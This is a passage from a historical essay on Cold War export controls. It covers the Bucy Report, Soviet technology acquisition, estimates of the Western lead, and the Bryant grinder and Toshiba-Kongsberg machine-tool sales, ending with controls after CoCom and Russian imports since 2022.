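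3. Products with detailed operating, application or maintenance information, such as jet engines and large computers. The know-how in these was usually out of date, since it came from the years when the maker designed the product.

Within the second category, the task force worried most about keystone equipment, the one machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. Blocking that machine could stop the line even if the buyer could get everything else. Computer-controlled machines were often keystones and especially valuable because a factory could switch them from one product to another.

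The task force also ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, from the most active, in which the seller taught the buyer over several years, to the most passive, in which the buyer saw only what the seller was already showing the public.

| How much they transfer | Ways of transferring technology |
| --- | --- |
| Most | Turnkey factories (complete plants, ready to run); licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in high-technology fields |
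| Some | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
| Least | Licences without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The task force admitted that the ranking was somewhat arbitrary, but the four subcommittees had agreed closely on it. The name of a deal was a poor guide to its danger, because a patent licence alone gave the buyer a legal right to make something, while a licence that included teaching could give it the ability.

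On this view, most sales of finished products did little harm. The task force thought a rival could rarely learn a maker's current methods by taking its product apart, so officials should ask only what the product would let the buyer do. It wanted CoCom to shorten its list drastically and spend the time saved on the few dangerous deals. Many members worked for companies that sold high-technology products, so they had a stake in this advice. However, they also wanted tighter control of the licences and factory contracts those companies could sell.

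### Revolutionary and evolutionary advances

The Defense Science Board task force considered lead time "extremely perishable". A leading country has to find each improvement for itself, while a country behind it makes its own improvements and also learns whatever has become widely known, so it narrows the gap even if nobody sells it anything.

The task force distinguished evolutionary advances, the small improvements that come from daily practice, from revolutionary advances, which depart from current practice and can put a country years ahead at once. Revolutionary advances were easier to protect because few people knew how to make them work, their owners knew they were valuable, and a rival might need experience in another field before it could use them. It therefore concluded that the United States should refuse to export a technology that would be revolutionary for the receiving country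 but could approve one that would be evolutionary.

This rule gives a rough estimate of the delay that refusing a licence would add. The task force told officials to compare what the buyer would gain immediately with what it would eventually gain from its own work and from the general spread of knowledge. Refusing to sell a process that Soviet factories would master in a year without help adds at most a year, while refusing one that would take them ten years might add ten. The delay depends on the buyer as well as the technology, because a large enough bundle of small improvements helps a country that is far behind as much as a revolutionary advance would.

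Officials had to know how fast the Soviet Union would progress on its own, but American forecasts of this had been poor. Groves's forecast for the Soviet bomb was wrong by more than a decade, and the CIA's by about four years. The task force wanted people currently working with a technology in industry to make these judgements, with help from the intelligence agencies. That would probably have been an improvement, but engineers at a company such as Texas Instruments knew much more about American chip factories than about Soviet ones.

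### Promises about use, and know-how that cannot be recalled

American officials often approved a sale if the buyer promised to use the product for civilian purposes. The task force had little faith in such promises. For a small or medium-sized computer, checking amounted to an occasional visit by the seller's representative. For a large one, the seller had to keep staff on the site and submit a detailed monthly account of how the customer was using it. The seller was thus responsible for reporting its own customer. Its employees would also be making the report from inside the Soviet Union, without diplomatic protection. (China was reluctant to accept such conditions at all.)

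Even if a buyer kept the promise, its programmers and technicians gained skills by working on a large civilian computer, and its managers gained practice in running complicated systems. The government could later redirect these people and their skills to military work. Lind and Mastanduno read this as an argument for controlling commercial computers, but the task force itself concluded only that safeguards could not prevent this transfer of skills.

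The task force had a stronger objection to sharing know-how: "The release of know-how is an irreversible decision." A government can stop supplying spare parts for a machine, but it cannot make an engineer forget how to build one. This justifies more caution about teaching than about selling. But the engineer's knowledge loses value over time, as the task force's own account of perishable lead time implies. A country that learned the methods of 1975 and failed to improve on them would be well behind again by 1985.

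The task force did not trust CoCom with the most critical know-how and thought the United States should keep it at home. It also thought that any member that passed revolutionary technology to a communist country should receive no more strategic know-how, and that neutral countries such as Switzerland, Sweden and Austria should get only what the United States would be willing to send directly to the Soviet Union. The government could not rely on companies to guard their own secrets either. In three of the four industries, the prospect of cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market had repeatedly led some firms to sell know-how that their competitors considered proprietary. The jet engine industry had been the exception, but a recent incident abroad had raised doubts about it too.

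### The 1979 Act and the growth of the lists

Congress adopted much of this in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Act required the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies and to emphasize the three categories of export that Bucy's task force had ranked. The Militarily Critical Technologies List covered about fifteen broad areas, including computer networking, software, sensors, advanced optics, underwater systems and directed energy.

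The task force had wanted fewer controls on products in exchange for tighter controls on know-how. The government tightened controls on know-how but kept most of the controls on products. An official definition of technology, reprinted in Congressional Research Service (1982), included keystone equipment and finished products as well as know-how. The Pentagon kept controls on personal computers in the 1980s even though anyone could buy them in a thousand shops, as The Economist pointed out in 1984.

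Part of the problem was that know-how is even harder than goods to sort into civilian and military, so a list of it has no obvious limit. Lind and Mastanduno's first lesson from this history is that a narrow embargo tends to grow. They add two political causes for this growth. The 1979 Act let presidents restrict exports for reasons of foreign policy, and Carter and Reagan used it to punish the Soviet Union over Afghanistan and Poland. Members of Congress also publicised sales that had turned out badly, so officials learned to refuse exports when in doubt.

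The system became slow as well as broad. In 1979 GAO's *Export Controls*, an audit for Congress, found delay, uncertainty and a lack of accountability in American licensing. CoCom partners complained that the United States took too long to decide and was inflexible about what to control.

### What the Soviet Union obtained anyway

American officials learned a great deal about Soviet evasion from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T, the part of the KGB that collected foreign technology. In 1981 and 1982 he gave thousands of documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell and passed them to Washington. Because the documents showed what the Soviet Union was looking for, the United States could sometimes supply sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

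The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, ran the first. Design bureaus in twelve industries asked it for particular documents or single pieces of equipment, sometimes naming the company or even the person that had the item. The Commission passed the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year for this.

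One request was for technical documents on the IBM 370 computer, the model for the Soviet Ryad series. Another was for a Fairchild machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained the machine, and Soviet engineers saved several hundred man-years of work by copying its design.

The second programme bought large numbers of controlled machines for Soviet production lines, often illegally. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics.

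Many Soviet acquisitions were legal. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology first tried to obtain technology openly and turned to the intelligence services if that failed. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviet Union collected each year were unclassified, and collectors found useful material at ordinary scientific conferences. But the Pentagon's analysts thought that about 76 per cent of the items the Soviets considered most significant were embargoed, classified or otherwise controlled. The Western lists evidently covered many of the right items but did not prevent the Soviet Union from acquiring them.

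The embargo did obstruct some of the collection. The Soviet services satisfied only about a third of the commission's requests each year, in whole or in part, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as strong evidence that Western security measures had an effect. The evidence is weaker than that, because a request might fail for many reasons and collectors kept pursuing the unmet ones. Requests also grew by 15 per cent a year, perhaps because Soviet designers expected to get what they asked for.

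The Pentagon calculated that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year were benefiting by the early 1980s. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, told reporters that the West was "subsidizing" the Soviet military build-up. The breakdown that he gave them, which the Los Angeles Times (1985) printed, is less dramatic:

| Effect of Western technology | Share of projects |
| --- | --- |
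| Raised the technical level | 66% |
| Shortened or eliminated stages of research | 27% |
| Started a new project | 5% |
| Redirected a project | 2% |

Only about a quarter of these projects clearly saved time, though some saved a lot. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved them about five years and the equivalent of $55 million in research. These figures come from Soviet managers, who had reason to exaggerate their successes, but the Pentagon thought the figures were conservative overall.

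The time the Soviet Union took to field a new weapon stayed about the same. Its designers used what they had saved to put better technology into each weapon, which still shortened the American lead. If a fighter that entered service in 1983 had a radar that would otherwise not have been ready until 1988, the lead in that kind of radar had fallen by five years.

The Soviet experience also contradicted part of the Bucy Report. Most Soviet chips were copies of Western ones. Soviet engineers copied the Intel 8080A microprocessor so closely that they gave their version an equivalent part number, and they copied a family of logic chips from Texas Instruments, Bucy's own company. Pentagon analysts concluded that protecting products and equipment mattered as much as protecting know-how, because equipment was of more immediate value to the Soviet Union.

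The two positions are closer than they seem. Bucy's task force had denied that a rival could learn *current* methods from a product, and the chips in question were not current. Texas Instruments had introduced them in the mid-1960s, and they appeared in Soviet weapons from the mid-1970s. But the task force had underrated how much old chips could improve those weapons. The analysts also expected copying to become harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on each new chip, work out how they fitted together and then master the manufacturing process.

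### Estimates of the lead

Several officials and agencies estimated how far behind the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno report the first two estimates below. The third, from the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, is a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The fourth is from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*.

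| Who made the estimate | Field | American or Western lead | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maurice Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2 to 5 years | Judgement of the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls |
| Defense Department, 1985 | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, 4 to 6 in the mid-1980s | The Farewell documents |
| Intelligence agencies, NIE 11-12-83 | Technology ready for future military systems | About 5 years in general, up to 15 in parts of computing | Intelligence assessment |
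| CIA | Supercomputers | At least 9 years | First American delivery in 1976, and no Soviet machine expected before 1985 |

Mountain's 1978 estimate of a two-to-five-year lead is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's estimate of ten to twelve years only a few years earlier. He may have been describing electronics in general, while the department meant only microelectronics. They may also have differed on when to count the Soviets as having a chip, since a laboratory can have a working one years before a factory can make it reliably. The Texas Instruments chips fit the longer estimate if one counts from their introduction to their use in Soviet weapons, though Soviet factories may have been making them for some time before that.

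Mountain and the Defense Department both had a stake in their estimates. Mountain was defending the controls he administered (he had also sat on Bucy's task force), and the department wanted stricter enforcement in 1985. The intelligence agencies' estimate of about five years is roughly consistent with the department's later figure, and is the most informative of the four because it allows for differences between fields. In the same assessment, the agencies judged the Soviet Union to be ahead of every other country in chemical warfare and in some work on directed energy.

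None of these figures measures how much delay the controls added. Mountain thought that the controls had contributed to the lead, but this leaves open how much of it would have existed without them. The Defense Department's figures imply that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead by about six years, so an embargo with no leaks might have preserved those six years. That estimate is probably too high, because by the task force's reasoning the gap between two countries following the same technical path narrows even without stolen technology.

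How much of the remaining four-to-six-year Soviet lag was due to the leaky embargo depends on how well Soviet industry could have used Western chip-making equipment if it had been free to buy such equipment.

### Soviet absorption

Soviet industry was bad at using foreign technology. The economist Philip Hanson, whose work Lind and Mastanduno summarise, pointed to the chemical industry, which imported a great deal of Western plant without becoming self-sufficient. Soviet managers depended so heavily on their suppliers that in one case they made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told the operator to use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise. If Soviet chemical plants fell behind with Western equipment, Soviet chip plants might well have fallen behind even if they could have imported it too.

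Central planning was the main reason Soviet industry was slow to adopt new technology. A manager had to meet a production quota, and installing a new process could make him miss it. He had no competitors to fear and little to gain from satisfying customers. If he did want to try something new, he might not find a supplier, because enterprises in different industries had few direct links. The defence sector got the best scientists and equipment, but little of what it learned reached civilian factories, and civilian industry had little to offer in return.

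Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western plant, Western technology had advanced. A country that always copies will trail by at least the time it takes to make a copy. Because each generation of chips was soon obsolete, even a lag of a few years left the Soviet Union with much worse products.

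Lind and Mastanduno's second lesson is that these weaknesses held the Soviet Union back more than CoCom did. The Hoover Institution has published a similar argument that restricting access to Western technology will not change the rate of innovation in an economy that is not organised to exploit that technology.

Others thought the Soviet bloc was better at absorbing foreign technology. Bucy's task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had the resources, specialists and supporting industries to make good use of active teaching. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports*, an advocacy paper, claimed that the Soviet military could turn a newly acquired technology into a weapon in half the time the United States took. The Pentagon's analysts blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and secrecy for the Soviet need to keep importing ideas, but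 found that Soviet industry was assimilating Western equipment much better than they had thought.

These views are compatible if the military sector absorbed Western technology much better than the rest of the economy did, as its privileges would suggest. In that case, the embargo did little to hold back the civilian economy, which would have wasted much of what it bought. It probably mattered more for weapons, whose designers could use what they were given. Hanson similarly judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress.

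The Soviet Union's difficulty in absorbing foreign technology may have made parts of the embargo more effective. A country that cannot learn enough from one imported machine must keep smuggling in more, and each shipment gives customs officers another chance to intervene. The Soviet lag is therefore hard to divide into a share caused by the embargo and a share caused by bad management.

The West kept its lead in most fields, which is consistent with CoCom having succeeded, but also with it having had only a small effect on a rival that would have lagged anyway. Writers who are confident about CoCom's overall success tend to pass over this ambiguity. ChinaTalk concludes that it worked "for all intents and purposes", and the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* credits export controls with a critical role in the Western victory. If the aim was to stop the Soviet Union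 from becoming a military equal, CoCom failed, since Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades despite somewhat inferior electronics.

### Costs to allies and exporters

Lind and Mastanduno's third lesson is that enforcement sets allies against one another. The worst case began in December 1981, when the Polish government imposed martial law. Reagan responded with sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and in 1982 extended them to foreign companies using American technology. European firms had contracts to supply a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe, and much of the equipment for such projects was not on the CoCom lists.

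Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan's, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister accused the United States of declaring economic warfare on its allies. European governments told their firms to ignore the American order and fulfil the contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. The United States could not make CoCom's other members accept a restriction they had not agreed to, even though they were military allies facing the Soviet army and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact.

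American firms complained that they lost orders to European and Japanese competitors because their government's controls were stricter than its allies'. Japan's trade ministry administered its controls with about a twentieth as many staff as its American counterpart and required about a twentieth as many licences, according to IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. In 1987 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, estimated that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. That was roughly 4 per cent of the country's goods exports at the time.

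The estimate can only be rough. The National Academies panel noted that the control list and the trade statistics used different categories, so nobody could look up how exports of controlled goods had changed. Licence applications also do not show how many customers bought elsewhere to avoid the paperwork.

Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, chaired the panel, and its members included a former Secretary of Defense and a former director of the National Security Agency, so it was not hostile to defence. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* described a draft of the panel's study, which questioned the Pentagon's claim that export controls had saved billions of dollars in defence costs. The draft concluded that strict controls could help American security only in the "shrinking number of cases" where no other country had the technology.

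Richard Perle, who oversaw export controls at the Pentagon for much of the 1980s, thought the campaign to loosen them was mostly about money. He told the Multinational Monitor (1987) that "commercial greed" and an indifferent Congress threatened six years of hard work. The exporters did want the money, but Perle's complaint does not address the panel's point about foreign availability.

The panel also explained that exporters had become so important to the argument because civilian customers were often buying the most advanced electronics before the military did. In the early Cold War, the Pentagon paid for much of the leading work in aeronautics, propulsion and electronics, and new weapons could be fully operational before firms began selling the same technology commercially. By the 1980s the Pentagon had lost much of that head start, so the government could protect a military lead only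 by restricting products that firms were already selling around the world.

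## Machine tools sold to the Soviet Union, 1972 to 1994

Machine tools, which cut and grind metal into finished parts, were among the hardest commercial products to control because a factory can use the same machine to make parts for a pump or a missile. Many of the Bucy Report's "keystone" machines were machine tools. Two sales to the Soviet Union became standard warnings about lax controls. In 1972 an American firm sold grinders for ball bearings with its government's permission. From 1981 a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold milling machines for ship propellers by lying to their governments.

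### Axes, bearings and propellers

On an ordinary milling machine, a machinist turns handwheels to guide the cutter. On a numerically controlled machine, a computer moves the cutter through a programmed series of positions, so the machine can repeat a complicated shape without relying on a machinist's manual skill.

An axis is one direction in which the machine can move or tilt the cutter or the metal. A machine that controls two axes at once can follow any curve on a flat plate. A third axis lets the cutter follow a surface that rises and falls, though the cutter still points the same way. Two more, both rotations, let it tilt as the surface twists. A propeller blade twists from root to tip, so a five-axis machine can finish it in smooth sweeps, while a simpler one leaves ridges that workers have to grind off. Five axes are enough to bring a spinning cutter to any point at any angle, and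 extra ones can move a second cutter or the workpiece. In the early 1980s CoCom barred its members from selling to the Soviet bloc any controller that could run more than two axes at once.

Bearings must be precise because a missile steers by gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep their direction while the missile turns around them. An uneven bearing makes the wheel drift slightly. If a gyroscope drifts by a hundredth of a degree per hour, the error after five minutes of powered flight is less than a thousandth of a degree, but that could put a warhead roughly 100 metres wide of a target 10,000 kilometres away. Invention & Technology's *Small Wonder* compares the tolerances of guidance bearings to the thickness of a fingerprint.

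*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes two sounds that a propeller makes. One is cavitation, the noise of bubbles that form where the blades lower the water pressure and then collapse. The other is a set of tones that the blades make as they cut through the hull's uneven wake. The main tone's frequency is the number of blades multiplied by the turns per second, so a seven-bladed propeller turning once a second has a main tone of 7 hertz. That is too low for people to hear, but *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* (Miasnikov) notes that propeller noise below 10 hertz is hard to suppress and can travel several thousand kilometres, because seawater absorbs almost none of it.

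Accurate milling reduces cavitation directly, because a ridge or a slightly misshapen blade starts the bubbles at a lower speed. It has less effect on the tones, which depend mainly on the propeller's design. Sweeping the blades back, for example, weakens the tones because each blade then enters the wake gradually instead of all at once. A good milling machine can therefore make a quiet propeller only if someone has already designed one.

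### The Bryant grinders

The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Springfield, Vermont, made machines that ground the ball grooves in miniature bearings. The Soviet Union tried to buy 45 of them around 1960. The Commerce Department was willing to allow the sale, but the Defense Department objected, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and the Kennedy administration stopped it in 1961. In 1972, during détente, the Nixon administration let Bryant sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for about $20 million.

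Soviet missiles became much more accurate over the following decade, and supporters of tighter controls blamed the grinders. Accuracy mattered because a precise enough warhead could destroy an American missile in its silo.

The timing does not fit this story well. By 1973 the Soviet Union was already flight-testing the SS-18 and SS-19, the missiles that most worried American planners, so its engineers must have designed the original guidance systems before they had made much use of the grinders. The grinders could still have helped with the improved versions that appeared around 1980. But in 1985 the CIA lowered its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy, so some of the improvement that people had blamed on Bryant may never have happened.

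Defenders of the sale also said that the Soviet Union could have bought similar grinders elsewhere, and it certainly had some capacity of its own. It was training people to make gyroscope bearings from 1961, the year Washington refused the grinders. According to the company history of OK-Loza, a Russian bearing maker, the plant hired dozens of young engineers every year from then on. Specialists from the institute of Viktor Kuznetsov, who designed gyroscopes for Soviet missiles, were there almost constantly while they taught the staff.

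The CIA's 1982 report on Soviet acquisitions concluded that Soviet factories could probably have made good enough bearings on their own machines by rejecting an unusually large share, and that the American grinders let them produce in volume sooner. This middle position seems to me to fit the evidence best. If nine bearings in ten fail inspection, a factory has to make 10,000 to get 1,000 good ones. That much waste would ruin a maker of electric motors, but a missile programme could tolerate it. The sale therefore probably helped Soviet missile production, but nobody has shown that it gave Soviet designers an accuracy they could not otherwise have reached.

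### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The second case began in the autumn of 1979, when the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, to find propeller-milling machines. Wako Koeki found a supplier in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a historian's study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, describes the machines as two storeys high and able to cut propellers up to 11 metres across.

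The Soviet buyers insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. They already knew its work, because a Soviet energy-equipment factory had ordered 58 Kongsberg systems in the mid-1970s. Wako Koeki was attracting official attention by trading with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, a much larger trading house, handled the export.

King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives details of this sale and a second one two years later.

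| | First sale | Second sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Machines | Four nine-axis propeller-milling machines | Four five-axis propeller-milling machines |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| Description given to Japanese officials | A simpler model, for a civilian electricity project | Drilling machines |
| In use in Leningrad | Two by December 1983, the others later | All by late 1984 |

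Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the first four machines had two axes, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian government the same about its controllers. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Kongsberg employees restored the illegal functions after the machines reached Leningrad. The model named on the Japanese licence did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, but nobody at the ministry questioned it. Customs officers in both countries mostly checked documents, which were consistent with one another.

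Officials may have helped companies evade the controls or conceal the sales, as well as failing to look for violations. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports of a ministry memo explaining how Toshiba Machine could get around the CoCom rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* describes a Norwegian police report that found trade ministry officials in Oslo had destroyed important papers about the sales.

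Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy and needed orders. Wicken adds that many European engineers thought CoCom's real purpose was to protect American industry. The police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, though most could control only three axes.

Some Toshiba employees justified the sale by saying that other countries were breaking the rules too, and they had some grounds for saying so. The Norwegian police named firms in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain that they suspected of illegally re-exporting milling equipment, among them Ratier-Forest of France. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports the company's claim that French propeller equipment was already in the Soviet Union. Toshiba had an interest in saying this, but if it was right, the Japanese machines added to a capability that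 CoCom had already failed to keep from the Soviets.

Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, lost his job and threatened to reveal the sale unless somebody paid him. Nobody did, so in December 1985 he exposed it in a letter to CoCom. Pentagon officials preferred to say that they had worked it out from a series of clues. *Hard Then, Harder Now* opens with American analysts discovering advanced Soviet propellers in 1987 and an investigation tracing them to Toshiba. That account must be incomplete, because Kumagai had written to CoCom more than a year earlier.

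Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* describes an inquiry for Toshiba Machine's parent company, which found that the firm's managers had burned incriminating records. A Japanese court convicted the firm and two of its executives. The Japanese government banned the firm from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London estimates that the ban cost it more than $100 million, several times what it had earned from the two sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company.

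Members of Congress wanted more, and one smashed a Toshiba radio in public. In June 1987 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 1 for action over the sale. In a paper now in CIA files, the Reagan administration argued that mandatory sanctions would leave it no room to weigh the effects on allies, and that Japan and Norway were already strengthening their controls. Congress imposed sanctions anyway in the 1988 trade act, which barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and, with exceptions, stopped federal agencies from buying from the parent companies.

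Wicken thinks the sale alone does not explain this anger. That winter, the Pentagon's technology security office was fighting a campaign to loosen export controls, and it publicised the case to win the argument. Many in Congress were also angry about the trade deficit with Japan. Protectionists and exporters, who usually opposed each other, could both use the case against Japan.

### Why Soviet submarines became quieter

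American submarines had long been able to follow Soviet ones by their noise, but by the mid-1980s they were losing this advantage. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) describes the years from 1960 to 1980 as a "happy time" for American submarine hunters and the following decade as one of acoustic parity. Some American politicians claimed that the Toshiba machines alone had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth of its former level, which is hard to believe given the order of events.

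| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late 1960s | Soviet submarine noise begins a steady fall |
| About 1968 | John Walker, an American naval officer, starts selling secrets to the KGB |
| About 1975 | Soviet designers begin to concentrate on quietness after years of pursuing speed |
| Late 1970s | The noticeably quieter Victor III class enters service |
| 1981 to 1983 | Oscar, Kilo and Typhoon classes appear |
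| December 1983 | Two of the Toshiba machines are in place |
| 1984 to 1985 | Sierra, Akula, Mike and Delta IV classes appear |

The shift in priorities around 1975 comes from the Los Angeles Times (1985), which reported it two years before the scandal, so the dispute about Toshiba could not have influenced the report. Wicken, who gives the dates of the classes from 1981 onwards, also reports an estimate from Norwegian defence researchers that Soviet submarine noise had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, noise would have fallen to about a fortieth of its original level between 1967 and 1983, before the machines had done much work. If the politicians were comparing new submarines with those of the 1960s, the existing trend is more than enough to explain what they saw. If they meant a further twentyfold fall after 1983, the machines would have had to produce almost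 at once a reduction that would have taken thirteen years at the earlier rate.

In one anecdote, American submarines followed a noisy Soviet submarine to its harbour, and it was much quieter when it came out some time later. A new propeller could have caused this, but the shipyard could also have reduced the noise by working on the pumps and engine mountings.

The Akula is better evidence that the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1989), the Navy said its quietness came ten years earlier than expected. The Akula appeared in 1985, and shipyards fit the propeller late in construction, so the Leningrad machines could have cut one for it. Visitors to the factory also saw a very twisted propeller of the kind that suits a quiet submarine. Still, the Akula's hull and machinery must have been designed well before the machines arrived.

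American admirals mostly credited these other parts. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare, told the Senate in March 1987 that the Soviet Union had reduced the noise from equipment and from water passing over the hull, and he called the gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Norway's chief of defence had implied something similar in 1985, when he said that quiet diesel submarines, which also have hulls and propellers, were already too silent to find by passive listening alone. Wicken infers that most of the noise that gave nuclear submarines away came from their machinery.

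John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, put much of the blame on Walker, whose spy ring operated for seventeen years. Walker gave the KGB material that let it read American messages about submarine tactics, from which the Soviet Navy could learn how easily its boats were being followed. Some in the American navy reportedly called Victor IIIs "Walker submarines", according to The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine*.

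The National Academies' *Tactical Oceanography Symposium* is consistent with this. It says that once the Soviets understood why the Americans were so good at finding their submarines, they applied "straightforward, but costly, engineering techniques". On that view, American secrecy had protected the lead better than the embargo had, because the Soviet Union had lacked a reason to spend the money. But if noise was already falling in the late 1960s, the secrets Walker sold cannot explain the start of the quieting, because the decisions behind it came before he had sold anything.

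The Walker and Toshiba explanations can both be true. According to Wrubel, Walker's information sent the Soviet Union looking for the machines. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the Navy, said the Soviet Union had not stolen or bought most of its submarine advances, but he made exceptions for acoustics and production technology.

Production is where the machines probably mattered. Norwegian and American experts agreed that Soviet workers could finish a quiet propeller by hand, and American yards still did much of this work manually. It was slow, however, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. Even if the machines brought the first quiet Soviet propeller no closer, they would have let the navy fit good ones across the fleet years earlier. The Norwegian government itself regarded this as the serious military consequence of the sale. (Norway had reason to play down the damage,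 which makes the admission more credible.)

Wrubel cites a Pentagon official who estimated that the sale saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years to counter it. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody really knew the cost. The official's figure also seems to include the cost of countering quieter submarines in general, most of which the United States would have had to pay even without the sale by Toshiba and Kongsberg.

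But even if the machines were responsible for only a tenth of the quieting, the damage would still be at least $2.5 billion, about ninety times the $28 million that the Soviet Union paid for them. So an embargo on this equipment could have been well worth having, even though the case against the politicians' version of the story is strong.

### The decline of the American machine-tool industry

The United States was the world's largest maker of machine tools at the start of the 1980s but had fallen well behind Japan and West Germany by the end of the decade. The decline was under way before the Soviet Union's acquisition of the propeller machines became public in 1987. American machine-tool shipments fell by more than half between 1981 and 1983, and imports rose from about a quarter of American purchases in 1981 to about half in 1986. CEPA claims that Washington drove American firms out of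 business by tightening export controls after the acquisition, but it gives no figures, and its explanation doesn't fit these dates.

A better version of the argument concerns the controls that already existed. The journalist Kuttner, in *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, wrote that some 40 per cent of American industrial exports needed a licence and that about nine in ten individual applications were for sales to other Western countries. The government refused only one or two per cent of them, but the average application took 54 days, against two or three in Japan. Western customers who needed a machine quickly therefore had a good reason to order it from Japan.

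Wrubel describes a clear case of an American toolmaker losing a sale. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind when it learned that France could supply them, and took the case to CoCom. France had already exported such presses without asking CoCom but would not admit it, so CoCom refused the American application on the ground that no comparable machines had gone to the Soviet Union.

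Such cases did occur, but they were small. If an American company had won both of Toshiba Machine's Leningrad contracts, they would have added about half of one per cent to the roughly $5 billion of machine tools that the American industry shipped in 1981. Delays on Western sales must have cost more. But American makers sold most of their output at home, where they needed no export licence, and Japanese firms beat them in that market.

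Japanese makers had concentrated on standard numerically controlled machines that a small workshop could afford, and most of them used controllers from one supplier, Fanuc. American firms did more of their business in expensive special machines for aircraft and car factories. They let orders pile up during booms to avoid having idle plants in the next slump. In the late 1970s some of their customers had to wait a year or more, while Japanese importers could deliver from stock. Many American firms were small, and conglomerates had bought others and invested little in them.

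The strong dollar made all this worse, but it did little to help the Japanese firms that took most of the market. Between 1980 and early 1985 the dollar rose by about 80 per cent against the German mark but only about 15 per cent against the yen.

In 1986 the Reagan administration persuaded Japan and Taiwan to limit their machine-tool exports to the United States, arguing that national security required a domestic industry. Export licensing worked against that aim, as Kuttner complains, and probably lost American firms some foreign customers. I still think it contributed much less to the industry's decline than the other causes did, because an industry that was losing half its home market would have been in serious trouble even without export controls.

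### Suppliers and controls since 1994

CoCom members relaxed the rules on machine tools in 1990 and dissolved the organisation in 1994. Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees a list of sensitive goods but lets each government decide what to sell and to whom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that the arrangement names no target countries. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to the list, and China has never joined.

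The Wassenaar list still classifies machine tools by their number of axes, but it now also considers their accuracy. It covers five-axis milling machines that can return to the same position to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, with looser limits for large machines. Some Japanese and German makers also fit a sensor that disables the machine if its owner moves it to another site, which would have helped against a buyer who gave a false address.

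In 2025 and 2026 the most precise machines still come mainly from Japan, Germany and Switzerland, from firms such as DMG Mori, Makino and GF. China makes more machine tools than any other country, though its best are generally less accurate. An American embargo on high-end machines therefore depends on allies even more than it did in 1981, and one on ordinary machines also depends on China. (Controls on the machines that make computer chips are a separate and much tighter system.)

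In the two decades before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its arms factories re-equipped with European and Japanese machines. After the invasion, the United States, the European Union and Japan cut off the supply. Customs filings show that monthly shipments of numerically controlled machines from China to Russia rose from under $7 million in February 2022 to nearly $70 million in July 2023. Some Japanese and Taiwanese machines also reached Russia through dealers in third countries. Russian missile production rose during the war.

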